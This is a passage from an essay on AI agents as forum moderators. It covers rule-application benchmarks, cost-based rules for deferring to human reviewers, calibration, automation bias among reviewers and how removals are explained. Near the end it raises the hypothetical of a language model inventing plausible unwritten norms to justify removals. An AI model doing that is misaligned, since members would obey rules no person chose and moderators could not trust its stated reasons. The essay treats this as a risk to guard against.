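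To measure how much the text alone reveals, the team trained an older and smaller language model, RoBERTa, on the same decisions and calculated a score for each comment:

score = log₂(probability of the actual decision, given the text) − log₂(probability without the text)

A score above 0 means that the text made the actual decision easier to predict. After a dispute, moderators removed a comment that began "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" It scored −2.41, meaning RoBERTa estimated the chance of removal at only about 9%. Disputes among people generally scored lower than undisputed decisions by people, while disputes involving bots scored higher.

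Disputed cases were hard for RoBERTa when it had only the text, but a stronger model that could see the thread might handle some of them easily. The test therefore doesn't quite support Alipour and colleagues' conclusion that these cases are "inherently harder" and that better models may not be enough. The rest of the evidence is also limited. The logs come mainly from political subreddits that volunteered them, and they stop in November 2022 so that language models wouldn't affect the results. The six models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Llama 3.3, are weaker than today's.

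### Tests of newer models

Later tests in 2026 used stronger models and covered more communities. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit's archives for replies in which moderators told someone which rule they had broken. They paired each offending comment with an acceptable one from the same discussion, giving 13,371 pairs from 1,989 subreddits. For each comment, a model had to choose the broken rule from the subreddit's full list or answer "No rules broken".

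GPT-5.2 got about 58% right, compared with 50% for a program that always answers "No rules broken". This comparison understates GPT-5.2's performance, because such a program never catches a violation. Mazzoni and Failla report that, on the same test, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 41% of violations and passed 69% of acceptable comments when it saw only the comment. Wrongly flagging 31% of acceptable comments would be a serious problem in a real subreddit. But these comments came from discussions in which somebody had just broken a rule, so they were probably harder to judge than most.

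The scoring was also strict. On r/santamonica, one member told another "You must work for Dell" and insulted a third person. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others, but the right answer was a rule against calling people paid shills. A moderator would probably have removed the comment under either rule, so the mistake would matter mainly to the commenter, who would be given the wrong reason for the removal.

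Results varied a lot by type of rule. GPT-5.2 scored 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but 47% on rules requiring evidence and 43% on rules against low effort. The last two scores are below the 50% it would get by always answering "No rules broken". GPT-5.2 did best on the rules that most communities share. An AI moderator that seems reliable on insults may therefore be much less reliable on the norms that make a forum distinctive.

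The team's automatic labels seem sound, since three researchers checked 100 of the moderators' replies by hand and agreed with the labels for 96 of them. But the comments date from before March 2023 and the rules from November 2025, so the moderators may have been enforcing slightly different wording.

Training also helps models identify which rule was broken. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models to pick the broken rule from a community's list, using data from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models also worked on communities and rules that weren't in their training data.

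Past decisions can help a model apply a community's norms without any training. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev precedents as well as rules, it named the right rule for 62% of violations, up from 37%, in the six subreddits with the most examples. It passed about 68% of acceptable comments with or without precedents. Across the full range of subreddits, the share of violations matched to the right rule rose only from 35% to 44%. Small communities improved least because they have fewer relevant precedents, and they are also the hardest to build trained models for.

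Most of these tests used equal numbers of violations and acceptable comments, so they can't show how well models would perform at a realistic rate of violations. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Two of the researchers labelled every post, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 2.7% broke Bluesky's policy.

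The table uses the reported rates to estimate what each model would do with 1,000 posts. The first row repeats the earlier calculation for comparison.

| Model and rules | Violations | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, subreddit rules | 50 (assumed) | 22 | 28 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6, Bluesky's policy | 27 | 16 | 11 | 35 |
| Gemma 4, Bluesky's policy | 27 | 18 | 9 | 25 |
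| Gemini 3.5, Bluesky's policy | 27 | 18 | 9 | 15 |

Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged about 1.5% of acceptable posts, compared with 7.7% for GPT-3.5. Even so, nearly half of the posts Gemini flagged were acceptable. Gemma 4, which a forum could run on its own server, caught as many violations as Gemini but wrongly flagged more posts. Bluesky's moderation system wrongly flagged none of these posts but caught only 12% of the violations.

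Models flagged roughly twice as many posts when the policy contained only category names and short definitions as when it also contained detailed rules and exceptions. A subreddit rule that just says "be civil" resembles the shorter policy, so moderators could probably prevent many wrongful removals by adding exceptions.

Bluesky's policy applies to the whole platform and covers things like pornography, threats and rudeness, so the test provides little evidence of how well models apply local norms. The catch rates are also imprecise because only 27 of the random posts broke the policy.

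Lu and colleagues got the highest figures on Reddit comments. Their system, which matches new posts to past cases, reached 87% to 90% precision and 90% to 92% recall on r/braincels, r/theredpill and r/chapotraphouse. But the labels came from a dataset built to study how people behave before and after a platform intervenes, so the system may have learned something other than the subreddits' own norms.

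None of these studies tested Rules Hub, but Reddit presumably has a large record of how often moderators overruled the tool during its pilot. If Reddit published that record by type of rule, other communities would learn more about the tool from it than from any of these benchmarks.

### Which mistakes better models can fix

Better models should avoid most misreadings of the text. A capable model should not find a banned topic in the word "entrenched", and a newer one is less likely than GPT-3.5 to mistake a pun for an attack. Neumann and colleagues note that people expect problems such as bias and weaker performance outside English to become negligible as models improve. They add that moderators still could not fully control a model through a prompt.

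A better model can't make up for information it never receives. For example, r/OutOfTheLoop may remove questions that people have asked a lot recently, but GPT-3.5 couldn't check this because it was given one post at a time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with some of the rules in the test by Kachwala and colleagues. It scored only 44% both on rules about reposts, which require searching older posts, and on rules about karma, which require the account's score.

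Some of this information is easy to supply. Software can look up an account's karma, and an AI moderator with access to old threads could find nine years of friendly insults between Sam and Lee. But giving a model more to read doesn't always help much. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by only two to three points when it was also given the discussion, the original post, labels showing who wrote what, and any images. Moderators may have been relying on information the model still didn't have, such as a member's earlier warnings or a fight in another thread the day before.

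People sometimes disagree even when they read the same words. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how the news site AOL's AI system, its professional moderators and 863 registered users judged ten real comments from the site. The comments covered violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content and the exposure of private information. After the AI system and the moderators had dealt with each comment, the company that runs the comment sections asked the users whether to keep or remove them.

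The AI system and the professionals agreed on six of the ten. Users agreed with the AI system 65% of the time and with the professionals 54%. This doesn't make the AI system a better judge of what users want, because both it and the users were lenient, which produces a good deal of agreement by chance. The system could also be lenient because a professional would check what it published. It combined several signals, including scores from Perspective API, so it wasn't simply a language model applying a community's rules.

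The users' reasons are more informative. When they voted to keep a comment, 38% of the time they said it wasn't toxic, and 35% of the time they said it was toxic but not enough to justify removal. In the second group, users and professionals could agree completely about what a comment meant and still disagree about what to do with it. A better reader wouldn't settle that. (The users saw no usernames or surrounding discussion, so some of the disagreement may have come from missing context after all.)

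Disagreement also limits how well any model can score. The r/ChangeMyView moderators who disagreed with 26% of their forum's past decisions would have scored only 74% on a test that treated those decisions as correct. A model that scored 74% on the same cases would look mediocre, but it would match the past decisions as often as the moderators did. A model that scored 95% might have learned to copy the habits of whoever handled each case.

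A community can find out which problem it has by getting several moderators to judge the same old posts separately. They would first see only what the model sees, then everything they would normally look at. Suppose the model removes Sam's joke. If the moderators would also remove it until they learn that Sam and Lee are old friends, the model needs that information. If they would all have kept it from the text alone, the model has misread it. If they still disagree after seeing everything, the forum hasn't decided how much teasing it allows, and removing the joke favors the stricter moderators.

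## When the agent should leave the decision to people

If the railway forum's moderators can't agree on how much teasing to allow, an AI moderator shouldn't settle the matter by removing Sam's joke. It can leave the decision to someone else, but the community then has to work out when the agent should hand over a case and who should get it.

### A rule for handing over

The question of when has a fairly simple answer if the moderators can put rough numbers on their mistakes. Let p be the chance that a post breaks a norm, M the cost of missing a violation, W the cost of a wrongful removal and H the cost of a person's review. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. The expected costs are then:

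- **Leave the post up:** pM, since this is a mistake only if the post breaks the norm.
- **Remove it:** (1 − p)W, since this is a mistake only if the post is acceptable.
- **Ask a person:** H, whatever the answer turns out to be.

The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose the moderators think a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation (W = 4, M = 1) and a review is 0.3 times as bad (H = 0.3). If p is the probability that a post is a violation, the agent should leave the post up when p is below H/M, which is 0.3, and remove it when p is above 1 − H/W, which is 0.925. It should hand everything in between to the moderators.

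| Chance of a violation | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.60 | 0.30 | Leave up |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.30 | Remove |

With nobody to ask, the agent would switch from leaving posts up to removing them at p = 0.8, where either choice has an expected loss of 0.8. So with these values, a review is never worthwhile if its own loss is 0.8 or more.

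It therefore matters who chooses the numbers. Reviews take up moderators' time, while a wrongful removal mostly hurts the author, so a tired team could easily set H too high and W too low without meaning any harm. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) priced a mistake by the customers a business would lose over it, and put the cost of a review at about 64% of that. A hobby forum loses no revenue when a newcomer gives up, so it would need another way to value the harm to the newcomer.

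### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the posts given a probability of 0.9 break the norm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested calibration on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general-purpose models it tested were overconfident.

The usual repair is temperature scaling. It converts the model's probability to log-odds, divides by a number T, and converts the result back:

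log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, depending on the model. Even with the mildest correction, a probability of 0.99 falls to about 0.85. The railway forum's agent would have removed that post, but after the correction it should ask a person.

The estimate also needs correcting because half the items in the benchmark were harmful, and far fewer forum posts are. If 5% of posts break a norm, and the posts otherwise resemble the benchmark's, the odds that this post breaks one must be divided by 19. That lowers the probability from 0.85 to about 0.22, and the agent should leave the post up. The same post could therefore justify removal, review or no action, depending on which of these two corrections are made.

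Temperature scaling does not change which posts the model is least sure about, so it can't help if the model is confident about posts it misjudges. Hu tested this by assuming that people reviewed the half of the items the model was least confident about, which is more than most volunteer teams could review. For Gemma-2-9B, the error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% overall. For OLMo-2-7B, the error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%.

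The models tested were small and mostly from 2024, and the benchmarks covered general harms instead of local norms. A community could check a newer model's stated confidence by having it judge a few hundred random old posts, grouping the posts by that confidence, and counting how often the model was right in each group.

### When the norm is in dispute

Even perfect calibration doesn't help if there is no agreed answer. One of the railway forum's five moderators considers the comment "just print it" unconstructive, and the other four would allow it. If p means the share of moderators who would remove the comment, p is 0.2 and the agent leaves it up. That is probably the best result for now, but the agent has in effect settled the disagreement by majority vote when nobody had chosen to settle it that way.

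If the team were split three to two in favour of removal, p would be 0.6 and the agent would ask whoever was on duty. The outcome for the author would then depend on who that was, although the rule assumes that the person asked gives the right answer.

Logged disputes are uncommon (at most about 8% of the cases that Alipour and colleagues studied), but the agent needs a way to report them separately from ordinary doubt. Bachar and colleagues let their models answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" as well as yes or no. They propose sending cases with inconclusive evidence to senior reviewers and using cases with an inconclusive definition to revise the policy.

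The distinction is useful, though missing evidence doesn't always require a senior person. Any moderator can learn from the archive that Sam and Lee are friends, but can't learn there whether the forum allows "just print it".

### Teaching a system when to ask

Researchers have long studied when a system should hand a decision to a person, mostly under two names. In abstention, also called selective prediction, a system may decline to answer for a fixed penalty, so it asks for help when it is unsure. In learning to defer, the system also considers how well the person would decide. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) traces this second approach to papers from 2018 and 2020 that trained the model and its rule for deferring together.

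The difference between abstaining and learning to defer matters when people are no better than the model. Suppose an agent is 70% sure that a joke is friendly and 70% sure that a chatbot wrote an answer. Moderators who know the members will usually judge the joke correctly, but they may be no better than the agent at spotting chatbots. A system that abstains when unsure would hand over both decisions, while one that had learned to defer would hand over only the joke. Later work extends the method to choosing among several experts, and to experts who were not in the training data, according to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026). Being able to defer to new experts would suit a forum whose moderators change.

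Bachar and colleagues left the moderating model unchanged and trained a second, simpler model to predict its mistakes. The second model used the probabilities behind each answer, the first model's reported confidence and its "inconclusive" answers. Of about 900 text judgements by GPT-4o-mini, the second model sent 148 to people, while the best simple confidence threshold sent 331.

The reported savings are less convincing. The cost fell to $38, compared with $127 for never asking anyone, but the formula appears to count the saving from each caught error twice, first by excluding the error from those missed and then by subtracting its cost. Counting each saving once gives a cost of roughly $120. The method still needs far fewer reviews than a simple threshold, but at those prices asking people saves little compared with never asking.

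All of these systems have trouble learning from their own decisions, because they get feedback only when a person reviews one. If an agent is wrongly confident in its reading of sarcasm, it will stop referring sarcastic posts to moderators, and the mistake will go uncorrected. Saketos and colleagues address this by having the system use a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy until reviews justify a higher one, so it refers many decisions at first and fewer later. They tested the idea on maths and medical questions, for which experts can supply a correct answer. A forum could get some of the same protection by sending moderators a small random sample of the agent's confident decisions.

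### Whom to ask

The moderator on duty is the quickest person to ask and can usually see everything relevant. A senior moderator has seen more cases and may be more consistent with past decisions, but members would wait longer, and decisions would depend heavily on one person's taste.

A panel of members spreads that influence among people who have to live with the norm, but it takes more of their time. If each member's time counts as a loss of 0.3, a panel of three loses 0.9, which is more than asking could ever gain under the earlier numbers. Panels make more sense when one decision will settle many later ones. If ten similar comments follow, the loss is less than 0.1 for each. However, members may be less consistent than moderators, as they were on r/ChangeMyView.

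A vote of the whole forum is even slower, and it would show Sam's comment to hundreds of people who would otherwise not see it. Voting is better suited to the general question of whether regulars may tease each other. So the railway forum might send Sam's joke to whoever is on duty, because the missing fact is in the archive, and send "just print it" to a panel.

The choice of panel members affects who benefits from moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) used a dataset in which 16,221 people in the United States had each rated the toxicity of some of 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and said whether those comments should be removed. Chen and Lee simulated teams of 20 raters. For each comment, a randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it. They then calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had been removed.

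A team matched to the age, sex and education of Reddit's moderators reduced toxicity by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. A team matched to the general population reduced it more for women than for men. When the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

Matching the population did not help everyone. Black respondents got the smallest reduction of any racial group under all four realistic teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents did worse than others until they made up about 40% of the team. When a majority of five decided, that threshold rose to about 70%, so a larger panel can make a minority's position worse.

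The study did not count harm to people whose acceptable comments were removed, so a team that removed far too much would score well. The raters were also strangers applying their own standards, and the comments were chosen partly because people disagreed about them. Still, a forum that picks panels at random should expect them to miss some of what bothers its smaller groups. A subreddit about gender and identity could reasonably reserve panel seats for trans members when the dispute is about a comment aimed at them.

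### Juries that exist only in software

Chen and Lee suggest jury learning as one way to make this choice openly. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, start from the fact that most classifiers learn the majority's opinion without anyone having decided that they should. Their system works as follows:

1. It trains on each annotator's individual ratings, along with details such as race, gender and politics, and learns to predict how that person would rate a new comment.
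2. Whoever runs the system fills the 12 seats of a jury, for example with six women and six men.
3. The system picks annotators who fit the seats, predicts each one's rating and takes the average.
4. It repeats this with other annotators who fit the same seats and reports the middle result.

The jury's makeup can change with the subject, so that a comment about religion gets more religious jurors. The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the result. If replacing one juror turns a removal into an approval, the case is close and should probably go to real people.

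On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 Discord and Reddit moderators to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

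Nobody knows whether those changes were improvements, since there was no community to ask. The bigger drawback is that the simulated jurors never hear the case. They can only repeat the pattern of earlier ratings, while a real panel member could ask Sam what the joke meant or be persuaded by another member. The railway forum would also need regulars and newcomers to rate many comments before the system could imitate them, and by then it might as well ask a few of them directly.

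### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Handing a case to a person achieves little if the person simply agrees with the machine. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations, a task with no single right answer. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a language model. Without suggestions, a majority of each group of five chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have given. With suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident.

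Some of those suggestions may have been good ones that people would have missed. But the result undermines the common practice of measuring an AI's accuracy by how often people agree with it after seeing its answers. When Schroeder and colleagues treated the assisted labels as correct, GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, though its answers hadn't changed. If a platform reports that moderators upheld 90% of its AI's removals, they may have upheld some of them because they saw the AI's decision first.

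*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 people check figures that were presented as AI-extracted and contained planted errors. The figures came from tables of companies' carbon emissions, so this was not moderation, but each one had a correct answer. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counted. A bonus for accuracy made no real difference, and people who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

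People also made fewer corrections if they had to type in the right figure. Overall accuracy didn't suffer, because they also raised fewer false objections. Even so, if moderators can accept an AI's removal with one click but must write a reason to overrule it, they will probably reverse fewer removals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the tendency to over-rely on automated advice varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so communities have some control over it.

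Reviewers who are often wrong weaken the case for asking them. Suppose they make a mistake a quarter of the time, whichever way the right answer goes. Asking then costs H plus a quarter of the cost of the likely mistakes:

0.3 + 0.25 × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4)

With the railway forum's numbers, asking a person is now the best choice only when p is between about 0.74 and 0.83, instead of between 0.3 and 0.925. Most of the cases that seemed worth a person's time are no longer worth it, unless the forum can improve the reviews.

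An AI's advice can also change which arguments persuade a reviewer. In a March 2026 experiment, Li, Tu and colleagues (*Power Echoes*, 2026) gave 50 people real disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half of the participants saw suggestions labelled as coming from an AI, but the researchers had written them from the reasons given by the site's volunteer judges. To see what would sway people, the researchers also added a sentence to some versions of each dispute or changed how it was presented.

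Without suggestions, people's views shifted in favour of the business when someone cited a rule, made a threat, offered or asked for compensation, used technical language or wrote at greater length. This often happened even when it was the customer who did these things. One participant thought a business offering compensation was being sincere, while another called a customer's request for a discount unreasonable.

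The supposed AI suggestions weakened most of these effects, apparently by drawing attention back to the facts in dispute. But they strengthened the effect of citing a rule, and links to outside sources now helped the business too, even though the links were empty. One participant trusted them because of "the verification by AI", although no verification had taken place.

The experiment was small and tested ten kinds of change, so some of the weaker results may be due to chance. Real AI suggestions would also be less reliable than those in the experiment. Still, a forum has similar inequalities. When a regular who can quote rule 4 from memory argues with a newcomer who can't, a reviewer reading an AI's summary may give the quotation more weight than it deserves.

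*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, recommends having language models give human reviewers reasons in hard cases. Reasons can help, but they can also sway reviewers who see them before forming their own view. In the Dianping experiment, reasons that criticised one side's case moved people towards the customer, while reasons that only supported a side had no clear effect. Moderators could record their own view before seeing the agent's, at least for a sample of cases. The agent could also give the best argument against its own decision.

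### When the queue grows

So far H has been a fixed number, but the burden of asking a person grows as posts pile up. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) describe the usual practice on large platforms as two fixed thresholds with human review in between, much like the rule above. They argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time on quiet days and overload them on busy ones. Their system sends a post for review only if the harm this would prevent outweighs the delay it would cause to other posts. Saketos and colleagues similarly conclude that the best threshold changes with the backlog.

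Suppose that each post already waiting on the railway forum adds 0.05 to the cost of another review.

| Posts waiting | Cost of asking | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When ten posts are waiting, the agent stops asking moderators for a decision. This is efficient, but it treats members unequally. A comment with a 0.9 chance of breaking a norm gets a human review on a quiet day but is removed automatically during a heated weekend argument, when context probably matters more. To treat members equally, a forum could keep the removal threshold at 0.925 regardless of queue length and leave up the posts that moderators have no time to review. The forum would miss more violations, but nobody would lose a post because the moderators were busy.

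### Acting before anyone has looked

The agent also has to do something with a post while it waits for a decision, and there is a strong case for starting with an action that people can undo. Hiding a comment for an hour does less damage than deleting it, and a short mute does less than a ban. If the agent is wrong, a moderator can undo most of the damage. On Discord, this favours muting the user over deleting the message, because nobody can restore a deleted message.

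Hiding a post until the review is the better choice if the harm from leaving a violation visible, multiplied by the probability p that the post is a violation, is greater than the harm from hiding an acceptable post, multiplied by 1 − p. Leaving a member's home address up could easily be nine times as harmful as hiding an innocent post. If so, the agent should hide a post that may contain one whenever p is above 0.1. Leaving Sam's joke up for a few more hours would hurt hardly anyone, so it can stay until a moderator wakes.

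One objection to relying on moderators to restore posts is that the delay is also a harm, which is easy to overlook once the post is back. Someone who writes to a support group at three in the morning may need an answer within a few hours. If the agent keeps misreading one group's slang, that group's members will have to wait each time, and a record showing that moderators reversed every mistake will make the system look fairer than it is.

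Lykouris and Weng's model gives each post a limited lifetime, after which nobody views it. Hiding a post for that long has the same effect as removing it, so a hidden post needs a review deadline, and the moderators should decide in advance what happens if nobody reviews it in time. On the railway forum, a suspected insult could reappear after two hours if nobody had reviewed it, while a suspected home address stayed hidden.

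## Explaining a removal

Whether an agent hides a post for two hours or removes it for good, the post's author needs to know what happened and why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. About 42% first learned of the removal from the survey invitation. Reddit didn't automatically notify users of removals, and they could still see their removed posts on their own profile pages.

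### What an explanation is for

Suppose Sam replies to a newcomer's first layout with the joke about gluing with feet, and the railway forum's agent removes the comment. The information an explanation needs depends on its purpose. It could help Sam fix the comment or dispute the decision, teach other members what the forum allows, or help people check how the agent uses its power.

| Purpose | Who needs it | What it has to contain |
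|---|---|---|
| Correcting the post | Sam | What to change, and whether Sam may post again |
| Contesting the decision | Sam and whoever hears the appeal | The norm, the words that broke it, the facts the agent relied on and where to appeal |
| Teaching onlookers | Other members | The norm in general terms |
| Holding the enforcer to account | Members, moderators and researchers | A record of many decisions, showing who or what made each one and which ones moderators reversed |

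If an agent removes Sam's comment for teasing a newcomer, the explanation "Please save the teasing for people you know" would be enough for Sam to write a better comment. But if the newcomer is Sam's brother, Sam also needs to know that the agent took them for strangers, so that Sam can point out the mistake.

Even a detailed notice to Sam wouldn't show whether the agent removes jokes more often when the author is writing in a second language. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions, which moderators can do with Rules Hub's logs.

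A vague notice is little use for any of these purposes. One of Blackwell's interviewees complained that TikTok's notices mention only "a Community Guidelines violation". A user who gets such a notice can't tell what to fix and, in an appeal, has to argue against every guideline at once.

Explaining a removal in public can teach onlookers, but it can also embarrass the post's author. On Discourse's own support forum, someone who ran another community said they avoided public staff notices because people hate being "shamed". In the 2019 survey, though, perceived fairness did not clearly differ between explanations given as a public comment, a private message or a label on the post. The railway forum could avoid the problem by sending Sam the details privately and posting a general reminder about newcomers.

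### What happened when moderators gave reasons

About 40% of survey respondents had received an explanation. They were more likely to call the removal fair and slightly more likely to say they would post in the subreddit again. The effect depended on whether the explanation told them something new. Whether it came from a person or a bot made no clear difference, and 29% of recipients couldn't tell which it was. Jhaver and colleagues suspected this was because moderators and bots often send similar prewritten messages.

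In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Explanations lowered the odds that moderators would remove a person's later posts, and explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. A later paper by Jhaver reported that people who received explanations also posted less afterwards, although people in the survey had said they planned to do the opposite.

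Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain clear violations more often, and users probably also find those the easiest to accept and avoid repeating. Bots in 2019 mostly sent fixed messages, so the results don't show how people respond when a language model writes a new reason for each removal.

*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a more recent study with similar results, in which Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu examined about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users tended to break fewer rules and get more upvotes, especially if they had received an explanation or guidelines. They also seemed to learn from seeing other people's posts removed.

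The evidence on onlookers is mixed. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha (2023), in *Bystanders of Online Moderation*, studied nearly 5,000 people in each of r/AskReddit and r/science who had commented in threads where the subreddit had posted a removal explanation in June 2022. The team matched them with similar users who hadn't commented in such a thread and followed both groups for six months. The onlookers became more active, but moderators removed their posts at about the same rate as before.

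The rise in activity may have little to do with the explanations. Everyone in the onlooker group was active in June, while the others only needed to have posted in the previous six months, so some of them may already have become inactive. The team also couldn't tell who had read an explanation. It had to drop its planned comparison of explanations from people and bots because every explanation on r/AskReddit came from a bot and every one on r/science came from a person. It had hoped to include r/politics and r/technology too, but their moderators gave no explanations.

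The evidence is better for telling people the rules before anyone breaks them. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites a test by Matias in which r/science pinned a short comment at the top of discussions listing its rules. Compliance among first-time commenters rose by about 8.4 percentage points, and newcomers' participation rose by about 70%.

### How wording affects people's response

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million removal messages sent on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. The researchers looked at how much each person posted before and after the message, and how often moderators acted against that person again. From this they estimated the probability of three responses: posting much less ("self-censorship"), continuing to break rules ("resistance"), or doing neither ("compliance").

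Compliance was highest after messages from bots. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.045 higher than after messages from moderators' personal accounts and 0.078 higher than after messages from shared "modteam" accounts. The team suggests that people take a bot's message less personally and that a shared account makes an appeal feel impossible, but didn't measure either feeling.

The comparison probably makes bots look better than they are. More than half of bots' messages concerned account problems such as low karma, compared with 15% of messages from personal accounts. The gap between bots and personal accounts appeared for every type of violation, but moderators may still have handled the worst cases of each type themselves. A ban could also look like self-censorship, since a banned member stops posting.

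The team scored the wording of messages on 32 combinations of language features, such as length, warmth and use of numbers. It then tested whether each combination's effect on the three responses depended on the type of violation, a total of 480 tests. About 24 of these would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if wording never mattered, so the team corrected for the number of tests. Only 33 results remained significant, mostly concerning formatting mistakes and harmful or illegal content.

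For formatting mistakes, people resisted less when the message had more connecting words, such as "because" and "but". For account problems, more connecting words went with more resistance, perhaps because an explanation can't change how new an account is.

Longer messages about harmful content were associated with much more resistance (an estimated effect of 0.90, compared with 0.19 for account problems). Messages that cited numbers about the community also did badly, while friendly, emphatic ones with exclamation marks did better. Few features were associated with better compliance after a serious violation, and the team concluded that moderators can stop people who post harmful content more easily than they can reform them.

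In the paper's estimates, longer messages were associated with more resistance for every type of violation, including formatting mistakes. The abstract, however, suggests that elaborate explanations reduce resistance to routine removals.

These findings don't prove that changing a message would change anyone's behaviour. Just 967 bot accounts sent 86% of the messages, many presumably from templates, so messages with different wording often also come from different subreddits. Moderators may write longer warnings because their forum has persistent trolls. A message that reduces resistance isn't necessarily fair, since it may only discourage people from arguing. A sensible compromise is a short first message with a link to the details for anyone who wants to dispute the decision.

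### Suggested reasons and early warnings

Explanations take time to write, and in Georgia Tech's *Cleaning Up the Community*, Jhaver asks whether it is fair to expect this extra work from volunteers. Reddit began offering some help in March 2026. When a moderator removes a post or comment, a model suggests which of the subreddit's existing removal reasons fits best. PiunikaWeb reports that Reddit considers this most useful for communities with very long lists of reasons. One of the top comments under the announcement called it "AI crap I have to scroll past", and moderators on phones especially disliked the clutter.

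A more serious problem is that the suggestion comes after the moderator has decided. Suppose a moderator removes a comment because it restarts an old feud, and the first suggested reason is "off-topic". If the moderator accepts it to save time, the commenter gets an official reason that isn't why the comment was removed. Reddit could reduce this risk by asking moderators to write their reason in a few words before showing them a suggestion.

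Reddit's Post & Comment Guidance warns members and explains rules while they are still writing, before there is anything to remove. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier version that looked for keywords and text patterns. For example, r/AskReddit could use it to block titles that didn't end in a question mark. The experiment randomly assigned 97,616 people in 33 volunteer subreddits to have the feature or not.

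People with the feature submitted 13% fewer posts, but the number still up after 72 hours was 5.8% higher. AutoModerator removed 34.9% fewer of their posts, and their posts got more comments and upvotes. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly. The warnings seem to have prevented mechanical mistakes but done little about the cases that need judgement.

This is stronger evidence than the studies of removal messages because the team assigned the feature at random, although two of the four researchers worked at Reddit. But if a language model gave the warnings, it could wrongly tell a member that a draft broke "be constructive". A member who then gave up would leave no removal in the log and have no decision to appeal. A community that uses such warnings should therefore check the drafts people abandoned, if they agree to share them.

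### When the norm is unwritten

Sam's removal is hard to explain because the railway forum has never written down its norm against teasing newcomers. The agent could cite the nearest written rule, point to past decisions or state the norm outright.

"Be constructive" is the easiest reason to cite, and a tool that picks from a list of existing reasons encourages it. But the notice would mislead Sam, since the same joke under Lee's viaduct was no more constructive and stayed up. Other members might conclude that the forum bans all teasing, and enough of these notices would have the same effect as a ban.

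Vague rules also make people suspicious. One person in the 2019 survey, whose post was removed because it "didn't fit the aesthetic of the sub", disagreed and planned to post less. Others thought moderators kept rules unclear so that they could defend any removal. People who had read the rules before posting were less likely to think the removal was fair, perhaps because they had tried to follow them.

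Citing precedents is a more honest way to explain where the norm comes from. The agent could show Sam two similar jokes that moderators removed because the target was a newcomer, and one between friends that they left up. Sam could then argue that this joke is more like the one between friends. But if the agent shows only the cases that support its decision, it can make past decisions look more consistent than they were, so it should include the closest cases on both sides. It may also have to paraphrase the jokes to avoid repeating an insult or exposing another member.

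Relying on precedents also ties the norm to old decisions, including bad ones, and leaves Sam to guess what they have in common. Moderators can help by recording their reasons. PiunikaWeb describes a new Reddit training queue where experienced moderators can attach explanations to real examples for recruits. Those notes could also be useful precedents for members.

Stating the norm would help Sam most: "Regulars here tease their friends but not newcomers. This isn't in our written rules." It is also the most honest choice if the norm exists. But a language model can generate a plausible norm to justify almost any removal. If nobody checks whether these norms exist, members will start following rules that no moderator or member chose.

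Moderators should therefore approve the wording of an unwritten norm before the agent uses it in a notice. Publishing the norm will probably change it, as it would change the exemption for regulars with 200 posts, but members will then be able to object to it. Sam shouldn't face a penalty for the first breach, because there was no rule to look up.

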